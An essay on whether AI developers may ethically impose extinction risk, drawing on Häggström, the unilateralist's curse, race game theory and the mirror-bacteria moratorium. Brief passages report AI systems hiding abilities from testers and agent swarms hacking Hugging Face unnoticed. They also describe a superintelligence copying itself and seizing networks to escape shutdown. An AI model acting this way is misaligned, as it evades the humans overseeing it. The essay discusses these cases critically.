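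OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no deadly AI takeover followed. This doesn't show that the release was right. Hansson describes an engineer who lets a heavy load cross a bridge that has a 50% chance of collapsing, and she did wrong even if the bridge holds. The safe outcome is also poor evidence that the risk was low, because a model with a 2% chance of causing extinction would turn out safe 98% of the time.

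### Asking eight billion people

Häggström finds it plausible at first that Altman would act immorally by risking people's lives without their informed consent, but he thinks informed consent, an idea from medicine, works badly for large engineering projects. A patient can refuse an operation without preventing anyone else from having one, but nobody can opt out of a technology that might kill everyone, so a right to refuse it would let any one person stop it. If everyone had always had such a veto, technical progress would have come to a halt. Hansson, whom Häggström cites, holds that anything less than a veto should not count as informed consent.

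People on either side could also claim a veto. A patient whose only hope is a drug that AI might discover never consented to a ban on AI. She too has a complaint, though a weaker one than someone a company kills, if failing to help is less serious than harming.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and the voters are well informed, and he says we have had neither so far. He thinks companies need this consent even if there is no catastrophe, because their success would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. He also cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow down.

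An election would give a decision authority but would not necessarily make it fair, because a majority could vote to risk the lives of a minority who object. It is also unclear who should vote, since the leading companies are mostly American and only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States. Still, we let majorities set speed limits without asking each pedestrian to agree, and it is hard to think of a better way to decide for everyone. Voters could use Hansson's rule to judge whether a technology offers each person a fair bargain. The citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who examined recombinant DNA in 1976 showed that non-experts can handle such a question, though they decided for only one city.

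The Faust parameter raises the same issue, because people's numbers differ. If a company acts on its chief executive's number, he decides for everyone. If it acts on the lowest number anyone holds, each person has a veto, and if it acts on the median, the majority rules. Some philosophers argue that when we choose for other people we should follow their attitude to risk, or be cautious if we don't know it. That would count against letting an executive who is bolder than most people act on his own number. Supporters of this rule have also used it to argue that preventing extinction is less desirable than it seems, since a long human future might go badly. Mogensen objects to applying the rule to future generations.

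Many people first learned of the risk in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared this to hearing from Boeing's head of safety, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is too favorable to AI companies, because people can decline to fly but can't opt out of the risk of extinction from AI.

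### Why the companies go ahead

Häggström concludes that it is impermissible to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill us all, and then asks why the companies do it. He admits that guessing at other people's motives can be uncharitable, but he can rule out ignorance. Altman spoke repeatedly in 2023 of a worst case that would be "lights out for all of us". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the risk at 10 to 25%, and both men signed a public statement that year on the risk of extinction from AI. In Douglas's terms, if they are doing wrong, they are reckless rather than negligent.

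Häggström suggests four explanations and thinks they all contribute. The first is the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway. He quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", which echoes Oppenheimer. The second is each company's belief that humanity will be better off if it gets there first. Häggström supports this with the companies' history. The founders of DeepMind wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. The other two explanations are a macho confidence that the company can handle the danger, and ordinary business pressures.

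Every company founded to make the race safer also added a competitor to it, though each founder may have been sincere, and one may even have been right that his company was the most careful.

Häggström's list leaves out compassion, though he cites essays by both Altman and Amodei about the good that AI could do. Some builders surely want to cure diseases and relieve poverty, so compassion would be part of the explanation, as it was for some of the scientists at Los Alamos. It would not remove the need for consent, just as a doctor may not operate on an unwilling adult merely because he feels sorry for her. Nussbaum's demand that compassion stay within the limits of respect applies to engineers as well. Häggström likewise says of his own four explanations that an explanation is not automatically an excuse.

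### Three replies and how far they reach

The family in the taxi can safely wait for the bridge to close, but humanity faces other dangers while it waits. Defenders of AI can therefore argue that its risks should be compared with those of not building it. Suppose AI carried a 2% risk but eliminated the 3% risk that Ord assigns to engineered pandemics over the next century. Building it would then raise our chance of survival from 97% to 98%. If it removed only half the pandemic risk, building it would lower our chance to about 96.5%.

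This is a good reply to anyone who would accept no risk from AI, but a much weaker one to people who want to delay. Spread evenly over the century, Ord's 3% is about 0.3% per decade, so a ten-year delay would lower the total risk if safety research in that time reduced AI's risk from 2% to anything below 1.7%. The same commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* thinks that the other risks of literal extinction are vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, in which case waiting would add even less risk. AI may also make pandemics easier to engineer. Some defenders add that during a delay people would die of disease and ageing whom AI might have saved, which is a separate argument and harder to answer.

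A company can also reply that its own choice may not change the total risk. Suppose four companies could each build a dangerous AI model, and there is a 10% chance of extinction if at least one does. The risk stays at 10% if one company withdraws and falls to zero only if all four do. The company is therefore right that withdrawing alone would not reduce expected deaths. Häggström compares its behaviour to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse than if they had cooperated. Contractualists judge general principles as well as single acts, so they can also object that everyone at risk could reasonably reject a principle that let anyone impose a deadly risk whenever somebody else would have done so. The reply also gives a company no reason to oppose rules that would bind its competitors too.

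The last reply is that none of these probabilities is well founded. There are no past extinctions caused by AI to count, and the estimates vary enormously, so nobody can show that the present risk is above or below anyone's Faust parameter. The figure of 8,000 expected deaths is only an illustration, because Häggström chose one in a million as an example. But a company can't use this reply to call its product safe, because a very low probability would be just as poorly founded as a high one.

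Häggström accepts that there are no reliable estimates of the risk, and says developers must show that it is small before release. He doesn't think their current tests can show this, because no finite number of tests covers every situation an AI model will encounter, and a clever enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that more research was needed. This reminds Häggström of the physicists who wanted further work on whether a bomb could ignite the air.

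Hansson gives an example of why it can be reasonable to ask for more certainty without having a probability. He opens a revolver, checks it carefully and says he knows it is unloaded. If someone then points it at his head and asks whether she may pull the trigger, he can sensibly say no, because what he treats as certain depends on what he could lose. But he could have the revolver checked again, and eventually another check would add nothing. A developer needs to know what the equivalent would be for an AI model, and Häggström, who asks for a convincing demonstration that the risk is small, doesn't say what would convince him.

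## How restraint works among people who disagree: arguments since 2016

Häggström wants developers to show that a risk is small before they go ahead, but sincere people often draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose ten laboratories, all wanting only what is best for humanity, could each release a new technology, and a release by any one of them would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten decide correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

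Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* people can each act alone, and each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that somebody carries it out is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which approaches certainty as *N* grows. The name comes from the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the most optimistic person decides whether the project goes ahead, even though the average of everyone's estimates may be accurate.

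In the model, nobody is selfish and people's errors are not biased in either direction. Making builders more compassionate would therefore not remove the curse, and someone who feels intensely for the sick may be the one who overrates a cure.

Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to ruin large areas of farmland.

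The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. If all ten laboratories relied on the same faulty safety study, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken release would stay close to 10%. Real laboratories probably fall between these two cases, because they read the same papers but have different staff and hopes.

The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If a good project needs all ten laboratories to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the project has a 65% chance of failing. Strict informed consent would give everyone a veto, which would lead to too little action instead of too much. A single refusal can also defeat a moratorium, as Szilard found in 1939.

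### Conformity and the dissenters

Bostrom and his colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, people acting for the common good who could each take or block an action alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

Scientists who disagree about a release can share their evidence and reasons, though that takes time and may be unsafe if the evidence is itself dangerous. They can also correct their own judgement in private. A scientist who favours release can imagine that everyone else in her position has decided against it, and ask what they might have noticed. In one version of the model, which measures benefit in units of the typical error in an estimate, a person acting alone should proceed whenever she estimates the benefit to be above zero. With two people the estimate should be above 0.54, and with four it should be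 above 1.

People can instead keep their opinions and let the group decide what to do, as biologists did in 1974. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest laboratory director decide, would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 65% to 10%. Requiring six votes out of ten would cut it to about one in 6,800.

Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and his colleagues point out that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out people who never acquired the means because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among AI companies, for example, would exclude everyone who had declined to start such a company. They suggest that the people a project would affect might also deserve a vote.

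The principle might also have silenced people who were right. Bostrom and his colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. Most of those with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do harm, so it seems Ellsberg should have kept quiet under the principle. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, adds Galileo, the anti-slavery activist Harriet Tubman, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who made his colleagues wash their hands. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to specific harms.

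Bostrom and his colleagues reply that we may remember the successful rebels and forget the others, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that the curse may once have done some good by offsetting scholars' excessive deference to authority, but that science now rewards originality.

These replies are reasonable, but a simpler one is that none of these dissenters put humanity at risk of a mistake it couldn't undo. If Galileo had been wrong, other astronomers could have corrected him, and hospitals could have stopped handwashing if it had not worked. A commenter on the essay offers a good rule for such cases, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which lets dissenters argue freely.

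Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains where the principle matters. A chemist whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the danger. The curse is serious where society has no such check. His examples are extreme disasters too rare for institutions to have learned from, poorly regulated industries, and new technologies. He thought future AI would belong in all three.

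### When each side would stop if the other did

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone wants the same thing, but companies and countries also want to beat one another. Whether they can agree to hold back depends on what each would gain by breaking the agreement.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with two countries that could build nuclear weapons. Building costs 1, and a country that builds alone can take 2 from the other, for a net gain of 1. If both build, each loses 1. Each country should therefore build whether or not its rival does, although both would be better off if neither built than if both did. A promise not to build gives little assurance unless somebody can punish a country that breaks it.

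In an assurance problem, each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter would rather have his share of the stag, so he has no reason to break a promise to hunt it unless he expects the others to break theirs.

The essay argues that the race to build superintelligent AI may be an assurance problem, because a side that builds alone may kill itself along with everyone else. In its model, each side is equally likely to win if both build, and the winner's AI either works or destroys everyone. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and destruction −9. One side's expected payoffs are then as follows:

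| What the two sides do | 5% chance of destruction | 20% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Only the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If building carries a 5% chance of destruction, each side is better off building whatever its rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side is better off stopping if its rival has stopped. The threshold is 10% when destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% when it is 99 times as bad.

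Agreement is still not easy. At 20%, a side should stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is above 44%. If losing were three times as bad, that threshold would be 62%. Inspections matter more than punishments here because they let each side see that the other has stopped. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can slow down by degrees. Real companies can do the same, so each could test the other's good faith before risking much.

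Other models reach more pessimistic conclusions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe that would hit everyone deters nobody, however large it is, because it drops out of each player's calculation. In the table, this is true if the rival is building anyway, because the risk of destruction then lowers a side's payoff by 1.8 whether or not it builds too. If the rival would wait, a side faces that loss only if it builds, which gives it a strong reason to stop. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that slowing down is not stable, partly because leaders treat falling behind as an immediate, certain loss and catastrophe as a distant possibility. That may describe many leaders accurately, but they could come to see the risk differently.

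*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes disaster more likely because it leaves less time for caution. A side may therefore do better not to race, even if its rival won't stop. If the chance of destruction were 20% with one builder and 30% with two, joining the race would be worth −2.7, slightly worse than the −2.6 from letting the rival build alone.

In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?* (2026), the economist Kaushik Basu assumed that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that companies acting in their own interest may produce the worst outcome for everyone, so the industry must coordinate and the United States should seek an agreement with China. He added that even without an agreement, America would have no reason to "charge ahead at full speed". That is odd advice in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gets its worst result by holding back when the other does not,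 but it makes sense if racing adds to the danger.

Basu also observed that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had them, and suggested that a balance of power might restrain AI too. Such a balance might deter a government from attacking its rivals with AI, but it would not restrain an AI system that its own makers could not control.

Modest concern for the other side can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, in which promises can work. At a 5% risk, a side that builds alone gains 0.5 and its rival loses 1.4. If each side gave the other's losses half the weight of its own, building alone would be worth 0.5 − 0.7, or −0.2, so each would prefer to stop if the other did. This much concern would not be enough to make either side stop alone.

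Selfishness can have the opposite effect. A commenter on the LessWrong essay noted that for an individual leader, success might mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might value winning so highly that no realistic risk would stop him.

### A pledge that waits for others

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, describes an assurance problem among researchers, many of whom worry about the technology but believe they can't change its course alone. It proposes that each sign a pledge to stop work for at least *K* months on making AI more capable, if at least *N* employees of every leading laboratory also sign. During that time, a signatory could take leave or work only on safety. The names would stay secret until enough people had signed, but a website would publish a running count for each laboratory without naming the laboratory.

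The condition protects people from making a sacrifice that achieves nothing, because an employer would find it much harder to replace hundreds of engineers than one. Unlike an ordinary open letter, the pledge would also show how many people were willing to give up something important.

The proposal's weakness is that any one laboratory can block it. It names seven, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If each had an independent 90% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all seven would reach it is only 48%. Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal. Foreign researchers in America who lost their jobs would lose their visas unless they found another sponsor within 60 days. The organisers would also have to check where signatories worked without alerting their employers, and by its own account the proposal has no complete solution to this.

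Even a successful pledge might slow progress less than its supporters hope. A commenter suggested that progress may come to depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. Signatories would probably be more cautious than average, so the least cautious people would do the work that continued during the *K* months. This is the same worry as in the case of George the chemist, on a larger scale. A few months' delay might still be worthwhile if governments used the time. According to the proposal, if hardly anyone signed, that would at least weaken the claim that the industry can regulate itself.

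### Respecting people who want something else

The unilateralist's curse gives people a reason to hold back, since they may be wrong. Someone who was sure of her values and right about the facts could ignore it. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even she would have to take account of what other people want.

Clippy is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everyone because their atoms are useful. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would have a similar reason to kill people, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Replacing paperclips with something worth having would not make the killing acceptable. He thinks Clippy lacks "niceness", which he describes as a direct responsiveness to the preferences of others. If aliens don't want to die, their preference is a reason not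 to kill them, even if their way of life seems pointless. That reason isn't always decisive, and he doesn't extend the same deference to a sadist's wish to torture.

Carlsmith also thinks decent people respect boundaries. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who love making paperclips and stack them in their garages. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but it is the paperclip-makers' own business. If they honestly came to own most of the universe and filled it with paperclips, Carlsmith would call that a catastrophic waste, but would still distinguish it from killing people and taking their property. Boundaries do not protect everything people do behind them. Nobody may abuse a child in his own living room, for example.

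Niceness differs from compassion because it also requires attending to what others want, not just deciding for oneself how badly off they are. A builder who risks everyone's lives to rescue them from ageing may feel real compassion for them. But if most of them would refuse the gamble, she is not being nice. She is crossing the clearest boundary there is, and being right about how good the future could be would not excuse her.

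Carlsmith gives no formula for weighing the preferences of patients who want the cure against other people's. His emphasis on boundaries favours those who don't want to be killed, because a disease, however terrible, isn't an attack by another person. But he concedes boundaries are hard to draw, and a technology that harmed nobody while changing how everyone lived would be a difficult case. He also says respecting boundaries may not be enough for a good future, since a world could respect them all and contain no love or joy.

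Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, makes the related complaint that standard versions of consequentialism "implicitly make everyone a decider for the world". Under these versions, if I calculate that one outcome is better than another, I should bring it about, even if 99% of people disagree. He recommends that a superintelligent AI be humble and cautious and seek other people's support before it acts. It should take a small step, then wait to see what happens and how others react. The advice also suits human builders, except where the first step could be fatal.

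Consequentialists can reply that this criticism describes somebody who applies their theory badly. A person who cares about results should consider the chance that she is wrong, and should treat being the only one in favour as evidence that she is. Bostrom and his colleagues add that a rule consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would work best if people generally accepted them, has good reason to adopt a rule against acting alone. Carlsmith notes that consequentialists often defend keeping promises and respecting rights in the same way, as policies that do better in the long run than case-by-case calculation.

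This answers most of Schwitzgebel's complaint. But the rule helps only if people keep to it when their calculations favour an exception, which is when a consequentialist will be most tempted to abandon it. And if she knew she was right, she should go ahead according to her theory, while Carlsmith would still object on behalf of the people she overruled.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have had to put these ideas into practice with mirror bacteria, the subject of the scientists' warning of December 2024. Many biological molecules can be left-handed or right-handed. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, though chemists have made mirror molecules for decades and hope to use them in drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

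Mirror life once seemed attractive and safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recalls that George Church and Ed Regis, in *Regenesis*, imagined mirror organisms as a separate industrial biology that would neither infect other life nor catch its diseases. But as early as 1992, a letter in *Science*, quoted by Smith (2025) in *Opening remarks*, warned that such life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from ordinary life and said its makers should think about this before they started.

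The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several scientists turned against their long-held goal of creating mirror life because of their own analysis. A mirror bacterium might evade immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and escape the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. It could use fewer nutrients, but the scientists thought a sufficiently hardy one could still thrive. They could not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

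GMWatch reports that their recommendation covered even bacteria with built-in safeguards, and that they asked funders not to pay for such work. They would allow an exception only for compelling evidence of safety. This puts the burden of proof on the builder, as Jonas wanted, but the recommendation rests on a mechanism that other biologists can check.

Funders and scientific bodies responded quickly. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders confirmed they would not support attempts to create mirror life, and that the scientists who issued the warning knew of nobody still pursuing it. In 2025 the Institut Pasteur in Paris held a meeting on the risks, and the US National Academies ran a workshop. That October the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, and an international code of conduct, could prepare the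 way for government action. In 2026, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a scientific board that advises the UN secretary-general warned that self-replicating mirror cells could have catastrophic consequences.

Opposition has been mild. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026) describes symposia in Japan on progress "toward mirror life synthesis", where one speaker argued that creating mirror life would speed up the search for new drugs and for materials such as mirror silk. Other speakers discussed its dangers. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) criticizes the debate for dwelling on the risks and says there are also exciting opportunities. According to KZ24, British government advisers pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Scientists can investigate some of these doubts safely. *Microbial Primer*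 suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients to learn how mirror bacteria would cope with ordinary nutrients.

Mirror bacteria are an easier case for restraint than AI. The scientists were at least ten years from their goal when they gave it up, and they had no products on sale. They can still pursue many of the medical benefits with mirror molecules alone. Hardly anyone stands to gain by building a mirror bacterium first, so there is little pressure to race.

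The unilateralist's curse still applies, because more people will be able to make a mirror organism as the techniques improve. If 1,000 laboratories could do it, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that it was safe, there would be a 63% chance that at least one went ahead. A near-consensus among today's experts can't prevent that. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) therefore urges American policymakers to start now on laws and treaties, which take years, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

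Those laws will need to say where permitted research ends. If governments restrict only the final step, many laboratories may already have everything they need to take it. If governments restrict the earlier steps, they will stop useful work on mirror molecules, and more of the scientists whose cooperation they need will object.

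## Arguments for going ahead, and their critics, 2023 to 2026

People would lose little if biologists gave up mirror bacteria, but they might lose far more if developers gave up advanced AI or even delayed it. Many people think its builders should go ahead, for reasons more varied than the familiar contest between "accelerationists" and "doomers" suggests. Some doubt that the danger is real enough to create a duty. Others accept the danger but believe that delay would kill more people than it saved. A smaller group, the successionists, think it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks warned that some builders might risk humanity out of compassion for machines.

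### Is the danger too speculative to bind anyone?

In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that it should not. They allowed that a superintelligent AI, one better than people at almost any mental task, could in principle wipe us out. But they argued that species wipe out others by competing for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and that AI was doing none of these. AI depended on people for its electricity, chips and repairs, so they thought a clever AI would want to keep us alive, much as we want to keep the plants that make our oxygen. Only a fully automated economy would end this dependence, they wrote, and people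 would pass many "checkpoints" where they could stop before reaching one.

One example used to argue for going ahead is that early plants probably caused a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, although many of the victims were more intelligent than plants. The example supports the claim that intelligence isn't what makes a species deadly, but it also shows that a species can destroy others without meaning to. AI's dependence on humans also wouldn't protect us from a permanent loss of control. Farmers depend on their cattle and keep them alive, but the cattle have no control over the farm.

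Checkpoints for stopping development before a superintelligence exists matter more than the ability to switch one off. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent doomsday computer is "don't build one". In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider both kinds of stopping. They have little hope of stopping a superintelligence that already exists, because it could earn money, persuade people, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This argument is a little too easy, because they define a superintelligence as far better than us at nearly everything, and hardly any safeguard would work against such an opponent. Their doubts about stopping earlier are more convincing. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and competing companies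 have reasons to play down the danger.

Events in 2026 gave each side some support. KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) reports that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself, without alerting any human. People did find out, but only afterwards, and by September several chief executives were calling for a slowdown.

Even if the checkpoint argument is a good forecast, it can't free builders from a duty of restraint. Pinker's advice is itself an instruction to builders, and a checkpoint protects us only if the people who reach it are willing to stop.

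Richards and his colleagues also compare the worry about extinction to Pascal's wager. That is a fair objection to treating extinction as an infinite loss, but the case for caution doesn't depend on doing so. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study involving superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, that put the chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century at only 0.38%. In a population of 8.3 billion, that is about 32 million expected deaths, or roughly 400,000 a year, a third of the number killed in road crashes. A government that counted only people now alive could therefore reasonably put road safety first, but a company whose product had an expected toll of 32 million could hardly call that too small to concern it.

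Much of the sceptical writing is about what governments should put first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, thought that the greatest dangers came from people who would use AI to gain wealth and power, and that some of those people had signed the statement. They argued that if extinction was close, the executives who had signed should shut down their data centres at once, and if it was far off, the harms AI was already doing should come first.

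The dilemma overlooks dangers that are some way off but take a long time to prevent. It has also become less comfortable for sceptics since 2023, because some people inside the companies now speak of extinction within a decade. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report still found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. But Lazar and his colleagues were right that an executive who claims to believe in a large and near danger, and keeps building, should explain why. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems. Requiring majority support would be a stricter condition than most of the signatories proposed.

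A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as surveillance and biased software. Swoboda and colleagues looked for the effects that critics describe and found little sign of them. The success of ChatGPT explains the surge in AI investment better than fear of extinction does. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were right. One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development, but anyone can check the California example. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-off. Even a large one would not excuse builders, because an engineer who declines to build something dangerous takes no attention away from present harms.

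### Forecasts that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan later made a more careful case with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026). They object to numerical estimates of the risk of extinction by AI. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to base an estimate on. Someone with a reliable theory of how a process works can calculate its risks without past cases, but nobody has such a theory of superintelligence. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think putting a percentage on a vague fear makes it look like a measurement.

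Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary so much because they are sensitive to their inputs. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive advanced AI and uses them to estimate the chance that it won't. Suppose there are four such ways, they are independent, and we die only if all four fail. If each has a 20% chance of failing, the risk of extinction is 0.16%. At 50% it is about 6%, and at 90% about 66%. Reasonable people could defend any of these inputs, and the highest result is about 400 times the lowest.

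Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that because a democratic state has to justify its use of power, it should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models, for example, would have to explain to everyone who benefits from them why a guess should outweigh their interests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is a good one, but it seems to apply to companies too. A laboratory that releases a dangerous model exposes everyone to harm because of its own controversial belief that the risk is small, and reasonable people can reject that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. So an engineer who puts the risk at 10% can't cite them as a reason to ignore her own estimate. The Oxford philosopher Carissa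 Véliz is equally scornful of the forecasts, which she thinks vary widely "because we are clueless". But she told The Irish Times that technology executives, like bankers before the crash of 2008, are gambling with other people's lives more than their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour building resilience, such as preparing for pandemics, over trying to control a superintelligence. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* points out that a 2019 report priced adequate pandemic preparation at only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, and governments still did not pay for it. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep it under control as a tool. If so, they say, drastic measures would make matters worse. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this on several points,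 including whether AI must spread slowly and whether control is enough to make it safe when its goals differ from ours. Better forecasting won't settle this disagreement soon, because the two sides have different views of what AI is.

Some scientists doubt the mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they resemble religious ones. Nobody can safely test the claim that AI will kill everyone, just as nobody could safely test the claim that an atomic bomb would ignite the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller broke the claim about the bomb into steps they could calculate, and it failed. Researchers can break down the claim about AI in the same way, by testing whether models deceive their testers or help people make viruses.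 Khlaaf's demand is therefore fair to make of people who give a date for extinction and no details.

Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, said that making a deadly virus requires so many steps in the right order that it would probably fail, because "otherwise, drug design would be very easy". He may be right, but a builder who relies on this argument should expect less from AI medicine, because the difficulties that would stop an AI from making a plague may also stop it from curing ageing.

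### Doubt and levity

All the sceptics above give reasons for their views, so it is unfair to accuse them of treating the subject lightly, as people who worry about extinction sometimes do. Richards and his colleagues even say they would change their minds and be alarmed if governments built autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

Tone is a poor guide to how carefully people have examined a question. Fermi joked about igniting the atmosphere at the Trinity test, but his colleagues had already done the calculation. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander jokes that he offered Pinker a debate only because California forbids duels, and calls Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable, but he also answers Pinker's arguments. Pinker had said that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, and that any intelligent system must still learn about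 the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that later GPT models are plainly more intelligent than earlier ones, and that at some point they will surpass us. This answers Pinker's first claim better than his second, because even a brilliant chemist has to wait for the results of her experiments.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, treats extinction by 2030 as an absurd fantasy. But he also defends Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, against people who lied about how long he worked there or portrayed him as a Democratic operative. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* makes fun of employees who compare their percentages, imagining someone choosing 27% "just to be cheeky", but concludes that readers should not dismiss the warnings out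 of hand.

The charge of levity fits people who respond with ridicule or abuse instead of an answer. Those who spread stories about Coxon's politics gave no reason to think he was wrong. The charge also fits some people who stay silent, and silence is worse from a builder than from a columnist because the builder is creating the risk. An executive who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% is not expressing doubt by launching a more powerful model without mentioning that risk.

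### Counting the deaths from delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called fears of extinction overblown, but he also makes an argument that doesn't depend on that claim. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 argued that slowing AI would let people die whom AI could have saved, and called this "a form of murder". Max More had made a similar but milder argument in reply to Bill Joy in 2000.

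A laboratory that holds back its own work fails to rescue people, which most of us judge less harshly than killing them, so "murder" is the wrong word for that. A government that stops the laboratory does something more serious, because it prevents someone else from rescuing people. Even that can be right, just as a policeman should stop an ambulance that is about to run over a pedestrian, although there is a patient inside.

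Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about superintelligence, offers the more substantial version. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says that developing it is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette. Disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. He considers only the interests of people now alive, and assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could cure ageing.

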